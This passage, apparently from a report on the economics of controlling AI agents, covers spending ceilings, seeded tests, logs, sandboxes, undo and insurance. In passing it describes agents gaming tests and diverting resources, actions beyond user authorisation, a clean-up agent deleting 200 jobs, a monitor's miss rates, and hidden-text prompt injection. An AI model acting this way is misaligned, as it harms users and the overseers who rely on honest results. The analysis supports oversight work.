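To find where that point lies, one has to know the shape of S. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before, and then try two families of functions that fit this assumption. The first is v ÷ (αz + 1)^β and the second is v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how productive the spending is. In the second family, each extra dollar removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. For a given v, it is possible to rewrite the function as v × e^(−kz), with a single number k for productivity, and the best amount to spend follows in two lines:

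k × vL × e^(−kz) = 1

z = ln(k × vL) ÷ k

As a share of the expected loss, this amount is ln(x) ÷ x, where x is k × vL. The share peaks at 1/e, or about 37 per cent, when x equals e (about 2.718). It is lower on either side of that point because less productive spending prevents too little loss to justify more money, while more productive spending gives the firm the protection it wants for less. Gordon and Loeb prove that the same ceiling holds for the first family. In that family's simplest version (β = 1), a firm should spend at most 25 per cent of the expected loss.

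In the refund scenario, the expected loss without a control is $1,200,120, so the spending ceiling is about $441,500. A control can cost less than the ceiling and still not be worth funding. Random human review, for example, costs $394,200 but reduces the expected loss by less than that.

The ceiling can also conflict with a firm's own limit, because Gordon and Loeb's rule maximises average profit while Srivastava's limit restricts the loss regardless of profit. In the case where $441,500 is the right amount to spend, the remaining expected loss is also $441,500, above the $300,000 the firm will tolerate. To reach its limit, the firm would have to spend about $612,000, or 51 per cent of the original loss, and the last $170,000 or so would prevent only about $141,000 of expected loss.

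Gordon and Loeb also find that a firm shouldn't always protect its most exposed assets first. In their second family, protecting a very vulnerable asset can cost more than it saves. In one example with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10 and 70 per cent. For an agent, the equivalent might be a tool so easy to misuse that the firm would do better to remove it than guard it.

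The 37 per cent figure depends on several assumptions:

- The firm is indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average.
- The loss is not catastrophic.
- There is one threat, and the firm's spending doesn't change how likely it is.
- The firm can spend in small increments and already has basic security in place, so there is no large fixed cost.

The last of these does not hold for a firm launching its first agent. The firm may have to build a permission system, a log outside the agent's control and compensating routines before it gets any protection. Gordon and Loeb calculate that a fixed cost adds directly to the share of the expected loss worth spending, unless the cost is so large that no spending is worthwhile. For the refund agent, a fixed cost of $200,000 would add 17 percentage points to that share.

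Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every breach function that satisfies their conditions, and Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it doesn't. He constructed functions that meet all the original conditions and justify spending up to 50 per cent of the expected loss. By relaxing one smoothness condition, he brought the figure arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. In his examples, spending can remove a threat almost completely at a known price, instead of reducing it by ever smaller amounts. Some controls on agents work this way. If a firm expects to lose $1.2 million a year to wrong refunds, it should pay $1.1 million a year for a control that would stop them all.

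Attackers who adapt also raise the amount worth spending. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models both attacker and defender as choosing how much to invest, and finds that a firm may rationally spend up to the full potential loss.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) nevertheless proposes the ceiling as a budget rule for agents, under which a firm's spending on reviewers, automatic cut-offs and records of agents' actions should not exceed a third of the expected harm from those actions. Given the counterexamples and the fixed costs, this is too strict for a firm building its first controls. It makes more sense for a firm that already has controls and is considering a few more reviewers, because the returns probably do diminish at that stage, as Gordon and Loeb assumed.

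The right amount to spend may also change when a developer releases a better model. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) calculates the best spending on defence by multiplying the amount of AI a firm deploys by √(λθ) − 1, where λ is the size of the loss from a breach and θ is the AI's capability. For each unit of AI deployed, the firm should spend one unit on defence if λθ is 4, two if it is 9, and nothing if it is 1 or less. The units are abstract, so a manager can't use the formula to set a budget, but it implies that controls adequate for last year's model may be too weak for its successor.

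### Measuring a control before an incident

All these calculations depend on containment, which a firm can measure without waiting for a real loss. In a seeded test, a tester adds unsafe requests to the agent's normal queue without telling the reviewers which they are. One might be for a refund larger than the customer's payment, and another might come from an account that doesn't own the order. The tester counts how many the control stops and cancels the rest before any money moves.

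Drills test recovery. A team might send a mistaken payment to an account the firm controls, then time how long it takes to trace the money, retrieve it and repair the order record. Recovery lowers l, the loss per escape, but doesn't raise containment, because the money has already gone. In Srivastava's scenario, staff who audit 600 paid refunds a day and recover half of the missing money they find reduce the expected loss by $186,150, less than half of what the audit costs. In other cases, speed can matter as much as prevention. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), faster repair can shorten the time a system spends compromised even when attackers break in just as often.

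Fault injection means breaking part of the system on purpose. An engineer might shut down the service that checks refunds, or give the agent an out-of-date order record, and see whether payments stop or continue unchecked. Suppose the checking service stops 95 per cent of unsafe attempts when it is running but is down 2 per cent of the time. If payments continue while it is down, containment is about 93 per cent. A seeded test run while the service is up would still show about 95 per cent.

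A small test can make a control look better than it is. Suppose a tester plants ten unsafe refunds and the control catches all ten. By the same reasoning as for a run of days without an incident, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the control catches at least 74 per cent of unsafe refunds (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). The refund agent needs 75 per cent, which eleven catches out of eleven would show. The firm needs 29 attempts with no misses to show 90 per cent containment, and 59 to show 95 per cent. The second figure rises to 93 with one miss and 153 with three.

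Srivastava credits a control with this lower confidence bound, or with what its designers claimed for it if that is lower. The rule matters because the team that wants to expand the agent often runs the tests too. If the firm credited the observed rate, three catches out of three would count as a perfect control, and the team would have no reason to keep testing. With the lower bound, the team has to test more to get more credit.

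An independent review of an earlier version of his own software found that it approved the expansion to 1,644 refunds a day after reviewers had caught none of 59 planted attempts. The program had used the planned catch rate of 85 per cent instead of the test result.

Firms should be just as careful when they combine two controls, because the attempts that fool one may also fool the other. If an automated check and a human reviewer each catch 85 per cent of all unsafe attempts, about 2 per cent (15 per cent of 15 per cent) will get past both only if their misses are independent. Srivastava gives credit for the second control only if the tester has measured it on attempts that escaped the first, or has tested both together end to end.

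Testing a control on real traffic takes longer than planting unsafe attempts. If 1 per cent of refunds are unsafe, the firm should expect 59 unsafe attempts in 5,900 refunds, but it needs 7,211 refunds, or 24 days of the pilot, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least 59. If one refund in 10,000 were unsafe, 59 attempts would take more than five years at the pilot's volume. The firm still needs real traffic to estimate the rate of unsafe attempts and to count the valid refunds that the control blocks. Planted attempts measure containment only for the kinds of attempt the tester thought of. If a control stops every inflated claim but no impersonation of another customer, its score depends on how many of each the tester plants.

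### What a pilot is worth

The same method can show whether the information from a pilot or test is worth its price. Economists use two figures for this. The expected value of perfect information is how much better the firm would do on average if it knew the truth before deciding, and no experiment can be worth more than that. The expected value of sample information is how much better the firm would do on average if it had the results of one particular experiment, which would still leave some doubt.

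Srivastava estimates that perfect information about an agent that pays refunds on its own would be worth at most $88,629. A live pilot would cost $200,000, which is more than the information could be worth. He recommends a $15,000 trial in which the agent makes decisions but nobody carries them out. The trial would measure the agent's error rate but not real savings, and he doesn't calculate what that information is worth. For an agent that only recommends refunds to a person, he values an $80,000 pilot at $151,051 and would fund it.

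He also values a test of 59 planted attempts at $364,648. The firm in this example believes containment is about 70 per cent but isn't sure. Expansion would bring in $1.5 million, and the firm will expand only if the test raises its estimate enough to meet the loss limit.

All of that value comes from the limit. The $1.5 million gain exceeds the $1.2 million the firm would expect to lose with no containment, so a manager who looked only at average profit would expand without testing. Managers will pay to test a control if a bad result can stop the launch, but they will cut the test if it can't change the decision.

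### Guessed inputs

Srivastava's test measures containment, but he invented the figures it uses for the rate of unsafe attempts and the loss per escape. A firm might take these figures from incident records elsewhere, if they exist, but its own agent will have different tools and customers. Darapaneni and colleagues face the same problem and acknowledge that nobody has estimated the parameters of their model for deciding when a person should approve an agent's actions.

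A firm can misjudge how often refunds are unsafe and still make the right decision about a control. The automated checks in the refund scenario cost $42,568 a year and contain 72 per cent of unsafe attempts. They pay for themselves if more than about 0.05 per cent of refunds are unsafe, before counting the valid refunds they hold up. The firm guessed 1 per cent, so it could have overestimated the rate twentyfold and still be right to buy them. Random human review, at $1.80 per refund reviewed, pays for itself only if more than 1.06 per cent of refunds are unsafe. The firm's guess is just below that threshold, and no firm can estimate the rate precisely enough before launch to tell the two apart.

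The approval model of Darapaneni and colleagues shows how unstable that second decision is. Let a be the share of actions that the agent takes without review, c the cost of a review and h the expected harm from an unreviewed action. The cost per action is

c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

where β measures how far unreviewed errors lead to further errors. In the refund scenario h is $2.00 and a review costs $1.80, so if reviewers caught everything, the firm should review every refund. Since they catch 85 per cent, a review prevents only $1.70 of harm, and with β at zero the firm should review none. If β is 1.5, the value used in the book's illustrations, it should review about 98 per cent. The best policy swings from none to nearly all because of a number that no one has measured.

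Some evidence suggests that errors lead to more errors. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) studied 163 sessions of coding agents at work and 950 benchmark runs. In both datasets, a model that used recent errors predicted later ones better than a model that ignored them. They call the analysis exploratory, partly because their labels for errors are provisional. If the pattern holds, an average of 1 per cent could hide weeks with almost no unsafe refunds and one day with hundreds, when the reviewers would fall behind. It would also make the arithmetic behind seeded tests less reliable, because that arithmetic treats each attempt as independent.

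The rate of fraud can also depend on the control itself. In Srivastava's model of deliberate abuse, a fraudster gains G if nobody detects him and pays a penalty C if someone does, while an honest customer gets T. Cheating pays only if the chance of detection is below

(G − T) ÷ (G + C)

With G at 2, C at 3 and T at 0.3, the threshold is 34 per cent. Staff who audit 600 refunds a day detect exactly that share when the agent handles 1,500 a day, but only 31 per cent when it handles 1,644. Once the firm expands past 1,500 refunds a day, cheating therefore becomes worthwhile, and the 1 per cent the firm measured in the pilot no longer applies.

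### Rare losses and other people's losses

Expected loss summarizes risk well when losses are small and frequent. At full volume with no control, the refund agent would make about 6,000 unsafe payments a year. If these were independent, chance would usually move the annual loss only about $15,000 above or below $1.2 million, so the firm could budget for it like any other cost.

Expected loss is a poor summary of an event that may never happen. Suppose an agent with access to the production database has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, less than the salary of one engineer in many places. If the true chance is one in 100, the expected loss is $500,000. A firm can't tell which chance is right from a single agent's clean record. Testing a control is also expensive, because a firm would need 2,995 planted attempts without a miss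 to show that the control stops 99.9 per cent of attempts.

Even a correct estimate of the expected loss would not be enough to decide what to spend. Gordon and Loeb leave catastrophic losses out of their model because a firm that might not survive a loss should pay more than the expected loss to avoid it. One alternative, which Srivastava mentions as a possible extension, is conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst years, such as the worst 1 per cent. In the database example, that average is $5 million, a hundred times the expected loss. This figure is harder to ignore, although it still depends on the same guess of one in 1,000. For losses of this size, a firm has better grounds for adopting a fixed rule, such as never giving the agent the means to delete the database, than for calculating how much protection is worth buying.

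The firm's owners may put a lower value on the control, because they can lose no more than the firm's assets. If the firm has $20 million in assets, creditors, customers and anyone else with a claim bear the other $30 million of a $50 million loss. The owners may then value the control as if the loss were $20 million.

Smaller losses can fall on outsiders too. Suppose each wrong action costs the firm $200 and someone else $800. At the pilot's volume, the firm's expected loss is still $219,000, so its own $300,000 limit requires no control. If it counted the full $1,000, the expected loss would be $1,095,000, and it would need to contain about 73 per cent of unsafe attempts to stay within that limit. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015) includes a version of the Gordon-Loeb model that allows for such costs to others. A firm can easily include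 them in the formula, but it has no financial reason to unless someone makes it pay them.

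## Funding controls by what they save on an ordinary day

If a control pays for itself in a year when nothing goes wrong, a manager can fund it without guessing how often an agent will cause a loss. A decision log can help engineers find faults, a limit can replace a person's approval, and a working undo can let an agent retry after a failure. The team that uses the agent gets these savings within weeks, and that team often has to pay for the control.

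They are also far easier to measure than avoided incidents. Suppose a firm wants to know whether isolating its coding agents gets more work done. It assigns tasks at random to isolated and ordinary agents, and counts how many tasks each group finishes the same day. If isolation raises that share from 50 to 60 per cent, the formula used earlier for incidents gives the number of tasks needed in each group:

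n = 7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.40) ÷ (0.60 − 0.50)² ≈ 384

Twenty engineers who each hand over two tasks a day would supply enough tasks for both groups in about four weeks, whereas the incident example needed about 430 firm-years in each group.

### Logs

Media agencies, which buy advertising for clients, have begun to log what their AI agents do, mostly for everyday reasons. Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging* describes how an agency called Rise has been testing media-buying agents with a supermarket client. Rise monitors the agents with an audit log from PubMatic, a company that helps publishers sell advertising space. The log records the time and details of every change an agent makes. Rise's staff use it to notice when an agent goes outside the limits they set, and to reconstruct what it did and why.

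A log like this is useful in any campaign. If sales are poor, the agency can check whether the agent moved money between audiences, and if the client asks why, staff can show the change next to the original brief. The record of the change is better evidence than the agent's explanation, because a language model asked for its reasons afterwards writes a new account that may not match what led to the action. PubMatic's log is independent evidence in a dispute between Rise and the supermarket, but it would not be in a dispute between Rise and PubMatic itself.

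The log is less useful for checking bills because it doesn't show what an agent's work cost in tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models. Rise has to estimate the cost of its tests from licence fees, token spending, staff time and the share of the campaign budget that ended up buying advertising. One of its executives calls this "a very rough math equation". The case shows that an agency will adopt a log for everyday reasons, but Digiday gives no figure for the log's savings to compare with its cost.

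Logs also provide test cases for evaluating controls. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built a second model to approve or block its coding agent's actions. It tested that model on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, plus 52 cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Without records of ordinary use, a developer would have to invent such cases and hope they resembled real ones.

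Another team at Anthropic found wasted work by counting entries in a log. Malhotra (2026), in *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, describes an agent that opens an investigation whenever an automated software test fails. One morning the number of investigations per hour rose well above normal, which triggered an alert to the engineer on duty. Each investigation looked reasonable, but a single infrastructure fault had caused dozens of them. After the team told the agent to look for a shared cause before opening separate investigations, the number of duplicates fell, so the log was useful even without an incident.

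### Limits

Isolation can save time by making approvals unnecessary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before it changed a file or ran most commands. In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent can change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces both limits, so the agent can work inside them without asking. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the sandbox cut permission requests by 84 per cent in internal use.

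The approval requests it removed probably did little good. Anthropic's later account, *How we contain Claude across products*, repeats the 84 per cent figure and adds that users approved roughly 93 per cent of requests, paying less attention to each one as the number grew. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, although they also interrupted the agent more often while it was working.

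A manager can use the 84 per cent fall in requests to estimate the money saved. In an invented example, an engineer gets 50 requests a day and each takes ten seconds, so the sandbox removes 42 requests and saves seven minutes a day. Over 220 working days that is nearly 26 hours, worth about $1,925 at $75 an hour. For 100 such engineers the saving would be $192,500 a year, which may well cover the cost of building and maintaining the sandbox. The true saving could be larger, since an interruption takes up more time than the click itself, or smaller if engineers do something else while they wait. Anthropic, which sells the product, has published the fall in requests but not the hours saved.

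A sandbox saves approval time only if the firm already asks people to approve its agents' actions; otherwise it only adds cost. A firm that does ask could eliminate the requests at no cost by turning approvals off, as one Claude Code setting does, but Anthropic calls that setting unsafe in most situations. Anthropic also describes sandboxing as high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. The sandbox is therefore the cheapest way to save time only for a firm that has already decided not to run its agents unchecked.

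Caps that refill can also reduce the number of approvals people have to give. Malhotra points out that a simple permission either allows an action or forbids it. If an agent may not delete anything, a person soon has to do its legitimate deletions by hand. A cap that refills every hour lets the agent make a set number of deletions in that time without asking, and the number can be higher for its own files than for shared ones. Routine work goes ahead without a person, and the cap limits the damage a fault can do in an hour.

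His own example also shows that this convenience may not be enough to get a cap built. A clean-up agent at Anthropic lost the filter that specified which computing jobs to delete, so its command matched all of them. It deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds and affected the work of roughly 20 engineers. A neighbouring team built the cap on deletions after the incident, although the everyday savings had been available before it.

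Spending caps have a more obvious appeal because the bill arrives every month. At Dept, another agency that Digiday interviewed, some people have used 1.5 million tokens in a day. Dept now sends every request through a central gateway that chooses the model, so staff can't use the most expensive one by default. PMG gives each user a daily token limit. When someone keeps reaching it, managers either raise the limit or suggest a cheaper model. At an assumed $10 per million, 1.5 million tokens would cost $15, or $3,300 if one person used that many every working day of the year. A cap saves a lot of money only when many people or agents use tokens at that rate, or when an agent can repeat a task all night unsupervised.

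### Undo and retry

The refund agent gets little everyday use from reversal, because it should pay each customer once and has no reason to experiment. An agent that works by trial and error gets more. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM, describes a system of this kind for repairing faults in cloud services. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it, and a third plans and makes a repair. A fourth undoes the repair if it makes matters worse.

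The system judges a repair by a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers that set how much each problem counts. Before a repair, the system records the state of the service. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands while no other agent may change anything. If the score at the end is no higher than at the start, the repair stands. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses the commands, latest first, to return the service to its recorded state. In one example, the score rises from 12 to 18 during a repair but ends at 9, so the system keeps the repair. In another, a bad software image raises the score from 15 to 30, so the system restores the state that scored 15.

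The system can undo an agent's actions only if every command has an inverse. It therefore refuses commands it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can, for example by moving a file to a backup volume when the agent asks to delete it. Modern cloud management software makes this easier, because an operator gives it a description of the desired state and the software changes the service to match. To undo a change, the system can usually resubmit the previous description.

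Chen and colleagues tested three versions of the system on the same 13 repair problems from the AIOpsLab benchmark, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The last column shows each version's total cost divided by the number of problems it solved.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time per problem | Average cost per problem | Cost per problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 | $1.06 |
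| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 | $4.03 |
| Retry with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 | $1.27 |

Retrying without undo achieved almost nothing, because each new attempt started from the damage left by the last one. With undo, the system solved three times as many problems in a third less time and for slightly less money. It made seven more repairs than a single attempt did, at about $1.33 per extra repair, which is far less than an engineer's time would cost.

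Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the comparison is more informative because all three versions faced the same problems. If the nine problems solved with undo include the three solved without it, undo turned six failures into successes and no successes into failures. A split that one-sided would happen by chance about one time in 32 if undo made no difference.

Results on a second benchmark, ITBench, provide weaker support. The full system solved 9 of 18 problems, but on eight problems it relied on restarting the failed components. This worked because the testers' planted faults didn't survive a restart, whereas a real misconfiguration or a broken disk would. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and that perfect undo remains difficult when a repair touches an application's own data or outside systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research,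 notes that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from test environments and code repositories. A newer model might succeed more often on the first attempt, which would make undo less valuable on these problems, though firms would probably then give the model harder ones.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from DORA, a Google research programme on how teams build software. Its *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that people who used AI more also reported faster delivery and more instability, meaning roughly that more releases fail or need repair. A team might accept this if it could fix failures quickly enough, but DORA looked for signs that AI use reduced the harm instability does to products and staff, and found none. If AI brings more failed releases, teams will have more reason to roll them back. DORA also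 lists strong version control, which includes being practised at rolling changes back, as one of seven capabilities associated with larger benefits from AI.

Most of this concerns assistants, however, since 61 per cent of respondents never let AI make changes without direct oversight. Rolling back code is also far easier than reversing a payment, because programmers have kept old versions of their work for decades.

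### What surveys can show

The DORA report (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025) concludes from nearly 5,000 responses that AI mainly amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and problems. If so, a team that rolls back changes easily may do well with AI because of the rollback, or because it does most things well. DORA compares people with similar traits and surroundings to reduce this problem, but it can adjust only for what it has measured. Its survey also covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether easy rollback or success with AI came first.

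The same problem would affect any survey that linked spending on responsible AI, the usual corporate name for governance, testing and monitoring, to higher revenue or lower costs. Suppose 100 firms are well run and 100 are badly run. Of the well-run firms, 70 fund controls, and 80 per cent profit from AI whether or not they do. Of the badly run firms, 20 fund controls, and 30 per cent profit either way. Then 62 of the 90 firms with controls will profit (69 per cent), against 48 of the 110 without (44 per cent). The survey would show a gap of 25 percentage points even though the controls had no effect on profit. The cause could also run the other way, if firms already making money from AI can afford more governance.

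Self-reports are a separate source of error. DORA cites a study by the research organisation METR in which AI tools slowed software developers down by 19 per cent, yet the developers believed the tools had made them 20 per cent more efficient. If people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds up their own work, an executive's estimate of what a governance programme earned the company deserves little weight, especially if that executive approved the budget.

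One survey result counts against the argument from everyday savings. SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports that 81 per cent of IT and security leaders told Rubrik Zero Labs that agents made them less efficient overall, because auditing and monitoring the agents took more time than they were meant to save. By contrast, more than 80 per cent of DORA's respondents said that AI had made them more productive. Both groups may be describing their own work accurately. Developers notice the code that a tool writes for them, while security staff have to check what it did, so the gains and losses in time are split between teams, as they are between budgets.

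Rubrik has an interest in this finding because it sells data recovery. TechRepublic's *Fix AI Agent Mistakes With Rubrik’s Agent Rewind* describes its product for undoing agents' mistakes. In the same research, nearly nine in ten leaders said they wanted to reverse an agent's actions without restoring whole systems, which is close to what that product does. SC Media gives no sample size and quotes nobody from outside the company. The 81 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how many firms lose time, though the complaint is plausible. In the refund example, a random human review cost slightly more than the loss it prevented.

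Even at face value, the Rubrik figure mostly concerns people watching agents. Claude Code's sandbox saved time by removing the need to watch the agent, and STRATUS checks its own repairs with a formula. On an ordinary day, a control is likely to save money if it replaces human attention and to cost money if it requires more of it.

### The version that the savings pay for

Everyday savings can fund a control and still leave a firm badly prepared for an incident, because the finance director will reasonably choose the cheapest version that produces those savings. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a basic debugging trace costs $50,000 a year and saves $90,000 of engineers' time. A log fit for use as evidence, with longer storage, more fields and a separate copy outside the team's control, costs $80,000 a year and saves the same $90,000. Both pay for themselves, but the basic trace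 leaves the firm $30,000 a year better off. The manager therefore still has to justify the extra $30,000 by the losses the better log might prevent, though this is easier than justifying the full $80,000 that way.

Engineers usually look for a fault soon after it appears, so they may need only a month of traces. If the customer who should have received the refund complains after three months, the trace will have been deleted. To save storage, a team might also keep every failed run but only one in 20 successful runs. That is sensible for debugging, but the wrong refund was a successful run because the payment tool accepted the request and returned no error. There would be a 95 per cent chance that the firm had deleted the record. Anthropic similarly points out that when an attacker redirects an agent with hidden text in a document or web page, the log shows only a successful, authorised action.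 The text that the agent read would explain the action, but it is bulky and often private, and a team would drop it first to save money.

Making a control more convenient can also make it less strict. The model that approves actions in Claude Code works in two stages. Used alone, the quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of those that went beyond the user's authority. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first flagged, cut wrongful blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. Anthropic chose to use both stages and published both sets of figures. That may well have been the right choice, since users who are blocked too often can turn the checks off. But a firm that judged the system only by how smoothly work went would notice the drop in wrongful blocks and not the rise in misses.

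A token limit like PMG's controls the bill for running an agent, but that bill has little to do with how much damage the agent can do. The clean-up agent at Anthropic deleted 200 jobs in 90 seconds, and a daily token limit would probably not have stopped it. A firm needs separate limits on deletions and payments, and these save money from day to day only if they replace approvals.

STRATUS's undo has the same kind of gap. The system's severity score counts alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines, so a repair that silences alerts by damaging customer records could lower the score, and STRATUS would keep the change. Malhotra's rule for his own agents would help here. It lets them turn a skipped software test back on, because a mistake there makes the next build fail visibly, but it doesn't let them skip a test, because every check could then pass while a fault reached customers.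 Errors that nobody notices don't interrupt the day's work, so everyday savings give a firm no reason to guard against them.

Some controls have hardly any everyday use. An emergency shutdown is one example, because staff can stop a single stuck agent with an ordinary stop button. The emergency shutdown has to stop every agent at once, even when the software that normally manages them has failed, and cancel their credentials and any jobs they have started. Other controls may provide part of the groundwork at little extra cost. At Anthropic, a proxy outside the agent labels each job with the agent's identity, and any further jobs inherit the label. Malhotra's team uses these labels every day to enforce caps, and in an emergency the same labels would help staff find everything a faulty agent had launched. But someone would still have to build the shutdown and test it, which means interrupting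 agents that are working properly.

Recovery across several systems is harder still to justify by daily use. Engineers routinely undo bad changes in the order database, but after a night of wrong refunds, the firm has to make the order database, the payment provider's ledger, the stock records and the emails to customers agree again, without losing the valid orders that arrived in the meantime. An engineer who restores the database each week learns little about how to do this. Practising it takes people from several departments a day or more, and even a successful exercise leaves the product unchanged.

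## Leaving the price of controls to liability and insurance

If an agent escapes from a laboratory that skipped isolation, much of the damage may fall on companies that had no part in the decision. Economists call such a cost an externality, and the usual remedy is to make whoever caused the damage pay for it. A court can order a firm to compensate those its agent harmed, and an insurer can charge the firm in advance for that risk.

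If liability and insurance work as intended, nobody has to tell firms which controls to build. A firm that bears the losses its agent causes has its own reason to prevent them, and it knows the agent better than a court does. Caskey and Ozel's study of workplace injuries offers some support, because the link between meeting earnings forecasts and injuries was weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in insurance.

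### Developers and deployers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one developer sells access to a language model to several competing deployers. Its example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer first decides how much to spend on making the model safer. Each deployer then negotiates its own access fee with the developer. Next, the deployers decide how much safety training to add for their own use, and finally how much to sell.

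Only the deployers pay for accidents, through fines or a damaged reputation. The developer gains from a safer model only because deployers will pay more for it. A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the number of safety-training examples the deployer adds, and n is the number the developer supplies, including the model's starting level of safety. The term b is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent, and β measures how quickly training reduces them. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the developer's general examples fit each deployer's task less well. If ρ is 0.5, then 10,000 of the developer's examples do as much good as 100 of the deployer's own.

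Deployers spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer chatbot wins customers from rivals. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, partly at other agencies' expense. It counts all the extra sales as a gain, but the industry as a whole does not. In Tsoy's equations, a deployer's incentive to cut its costs exceeds the industry's by a factor of

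(2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ)

where m is the number of deployers and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how interchangeable their products are. With five deployers and γ at 0.5, the factor is 2.33. If β is 1, the amount of safety training rises with the square root of the incentive, so each deployer aims for about 53 per cent more than would maximise the industry's profit.

This isn't necessarily too much for customers. When the formula also counts their gains from cheaper products, the same five deployers fall about 3 per cent short of the best level, even before counting the harm that accidents do to customers. Adding competitors doesn't reliably help either, because each company then sells less and has less reason to spend.

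The developer may spend too little on safety because its work helps every deployer, but it recovers only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose deployers pay a flat subscription, both sides have equal bargaining power, ρ is 0.5, and deployers still add some training of their own. The developer then supplies about a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the industry's profit. The deployers would be better off if they jointly paid for more, but they negotiate separately, after the developer has decided what to spend.

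Heavier penalties for accidents would raise b. With β at 1, doubling b increases safety training by 41 per cent and cuts preventable accidents by 29 per cent, as long as the deployers' own training sets the level. Raising b also lowers profits, so some firms may delay using the model.

Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which become rarer in a predictable way as training data grows. It doesn't cover catastrophes. Its formula for how quickly accidents decline is about training, so it wouldn't apply to a payment cap or a decision log. The argument about incentives probably still applies, because a cap mostly protects the deployer that builds it, while an AI model that is harder to manipulate protects everyone who uses it.

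### A loss that many firms cause together

Competition between deployers can't solve the problem if the loss hits all of them. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pinter (2026) models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. The agents use part of it for something the owners don't want, such as passing a software test without solving the underlying problem. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a loss that destroys part of every firm's output becomes more likely. Each firm barely changes that likelihood, so it ignores its own contribution. As a result, firms in the simplest version of the model buy too much AI capacity.

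In Pinter's model, more spending on verification (checks such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for fake results) doesn't always make people better off. When all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, which makes human workers more valuable. Firms compete for a fixed number of workers, so wages rise. Higher wages reduce the profit from useful work, and since the agents in the model value profit as well as test scores, some of the diversion returns. Without the risk of a common loss, people would be better off if all firms verified slightly less than they choose to. Verification also makes a common loss less likely when that risk exists, and this gain may or may not outweigh the effect on wages.

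Moving a little money from AI capacity to verification makes people better off in the model. The firm has less capacity but controls it better, so its agents do about as much useful work as before and divert less. The common loss then becomes less likely, which gives agents more reason to do useful work. In practice, a firm might run nine well-tested agents instead of ten poorly tested ones.

The result gives a direction for spending but no amount. To estimate rough magnitudes, Pinter asked four AI models to guess the main parameters, and their central guesses implied a 0.1 to 1.3 per cent chance of a common loss over a year. These guesses are no substitute for data. Liability is a poor remedy for this kind of loss because a court would struggle to divide the blame among thousands of firms that each contributed a little.

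### How insurance prices a control

Under liability alone, a firm pays only after something has gone wrong. With insurance, it pays a premium this year to cover losses that might come later. The deductible is the part of each loss that the firm still pays itself, and exclusions are losses that the policy doesn't cover. The insurer can offer a discount to a firm that proves it has a control.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm's agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. The firm's insurance policy has a $250,000 deductible, so the insurer expects to pay 0.01 × $4,750,000 = $47,500 a year. It charges 1.5 times that, or $71,250, to cover its costs and profit. A control that costs $20,000 a year would halve the chance of the loss.

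| The firm's position | What the control saves the firm per year | Worth $20,000? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $25,000 | Yes |
| Insured, with no discount for the control | $1,250 | No |
| Insured, with a full discount | $36,875 | Yes |

If an insurer gives no discount for a control, the control is much harder to justify, because the insurer bears nearly all of the loss it would prevent and the firm saves only on the deductible. With a full discount, the firm saves more than it would without insurance, because the insurer's markup shrinks along with the expected claims. The manager can also show that saving to a finance director at the next renewal, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

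An exclusion can have a similar effect. If the policy won't pay when an agent acts without a required approval, the firm bears the whole loss, so a check that enforces approvals is worth as much to the firm as it would be without insurance.

If head office pays the premium, an insurance discount for using a control won't reach the product team that has to pay for that control. The insurer also needs proof that the control works, such as results from planted attempts to get past it or a log that the firm can't edit.

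### Pricing each action

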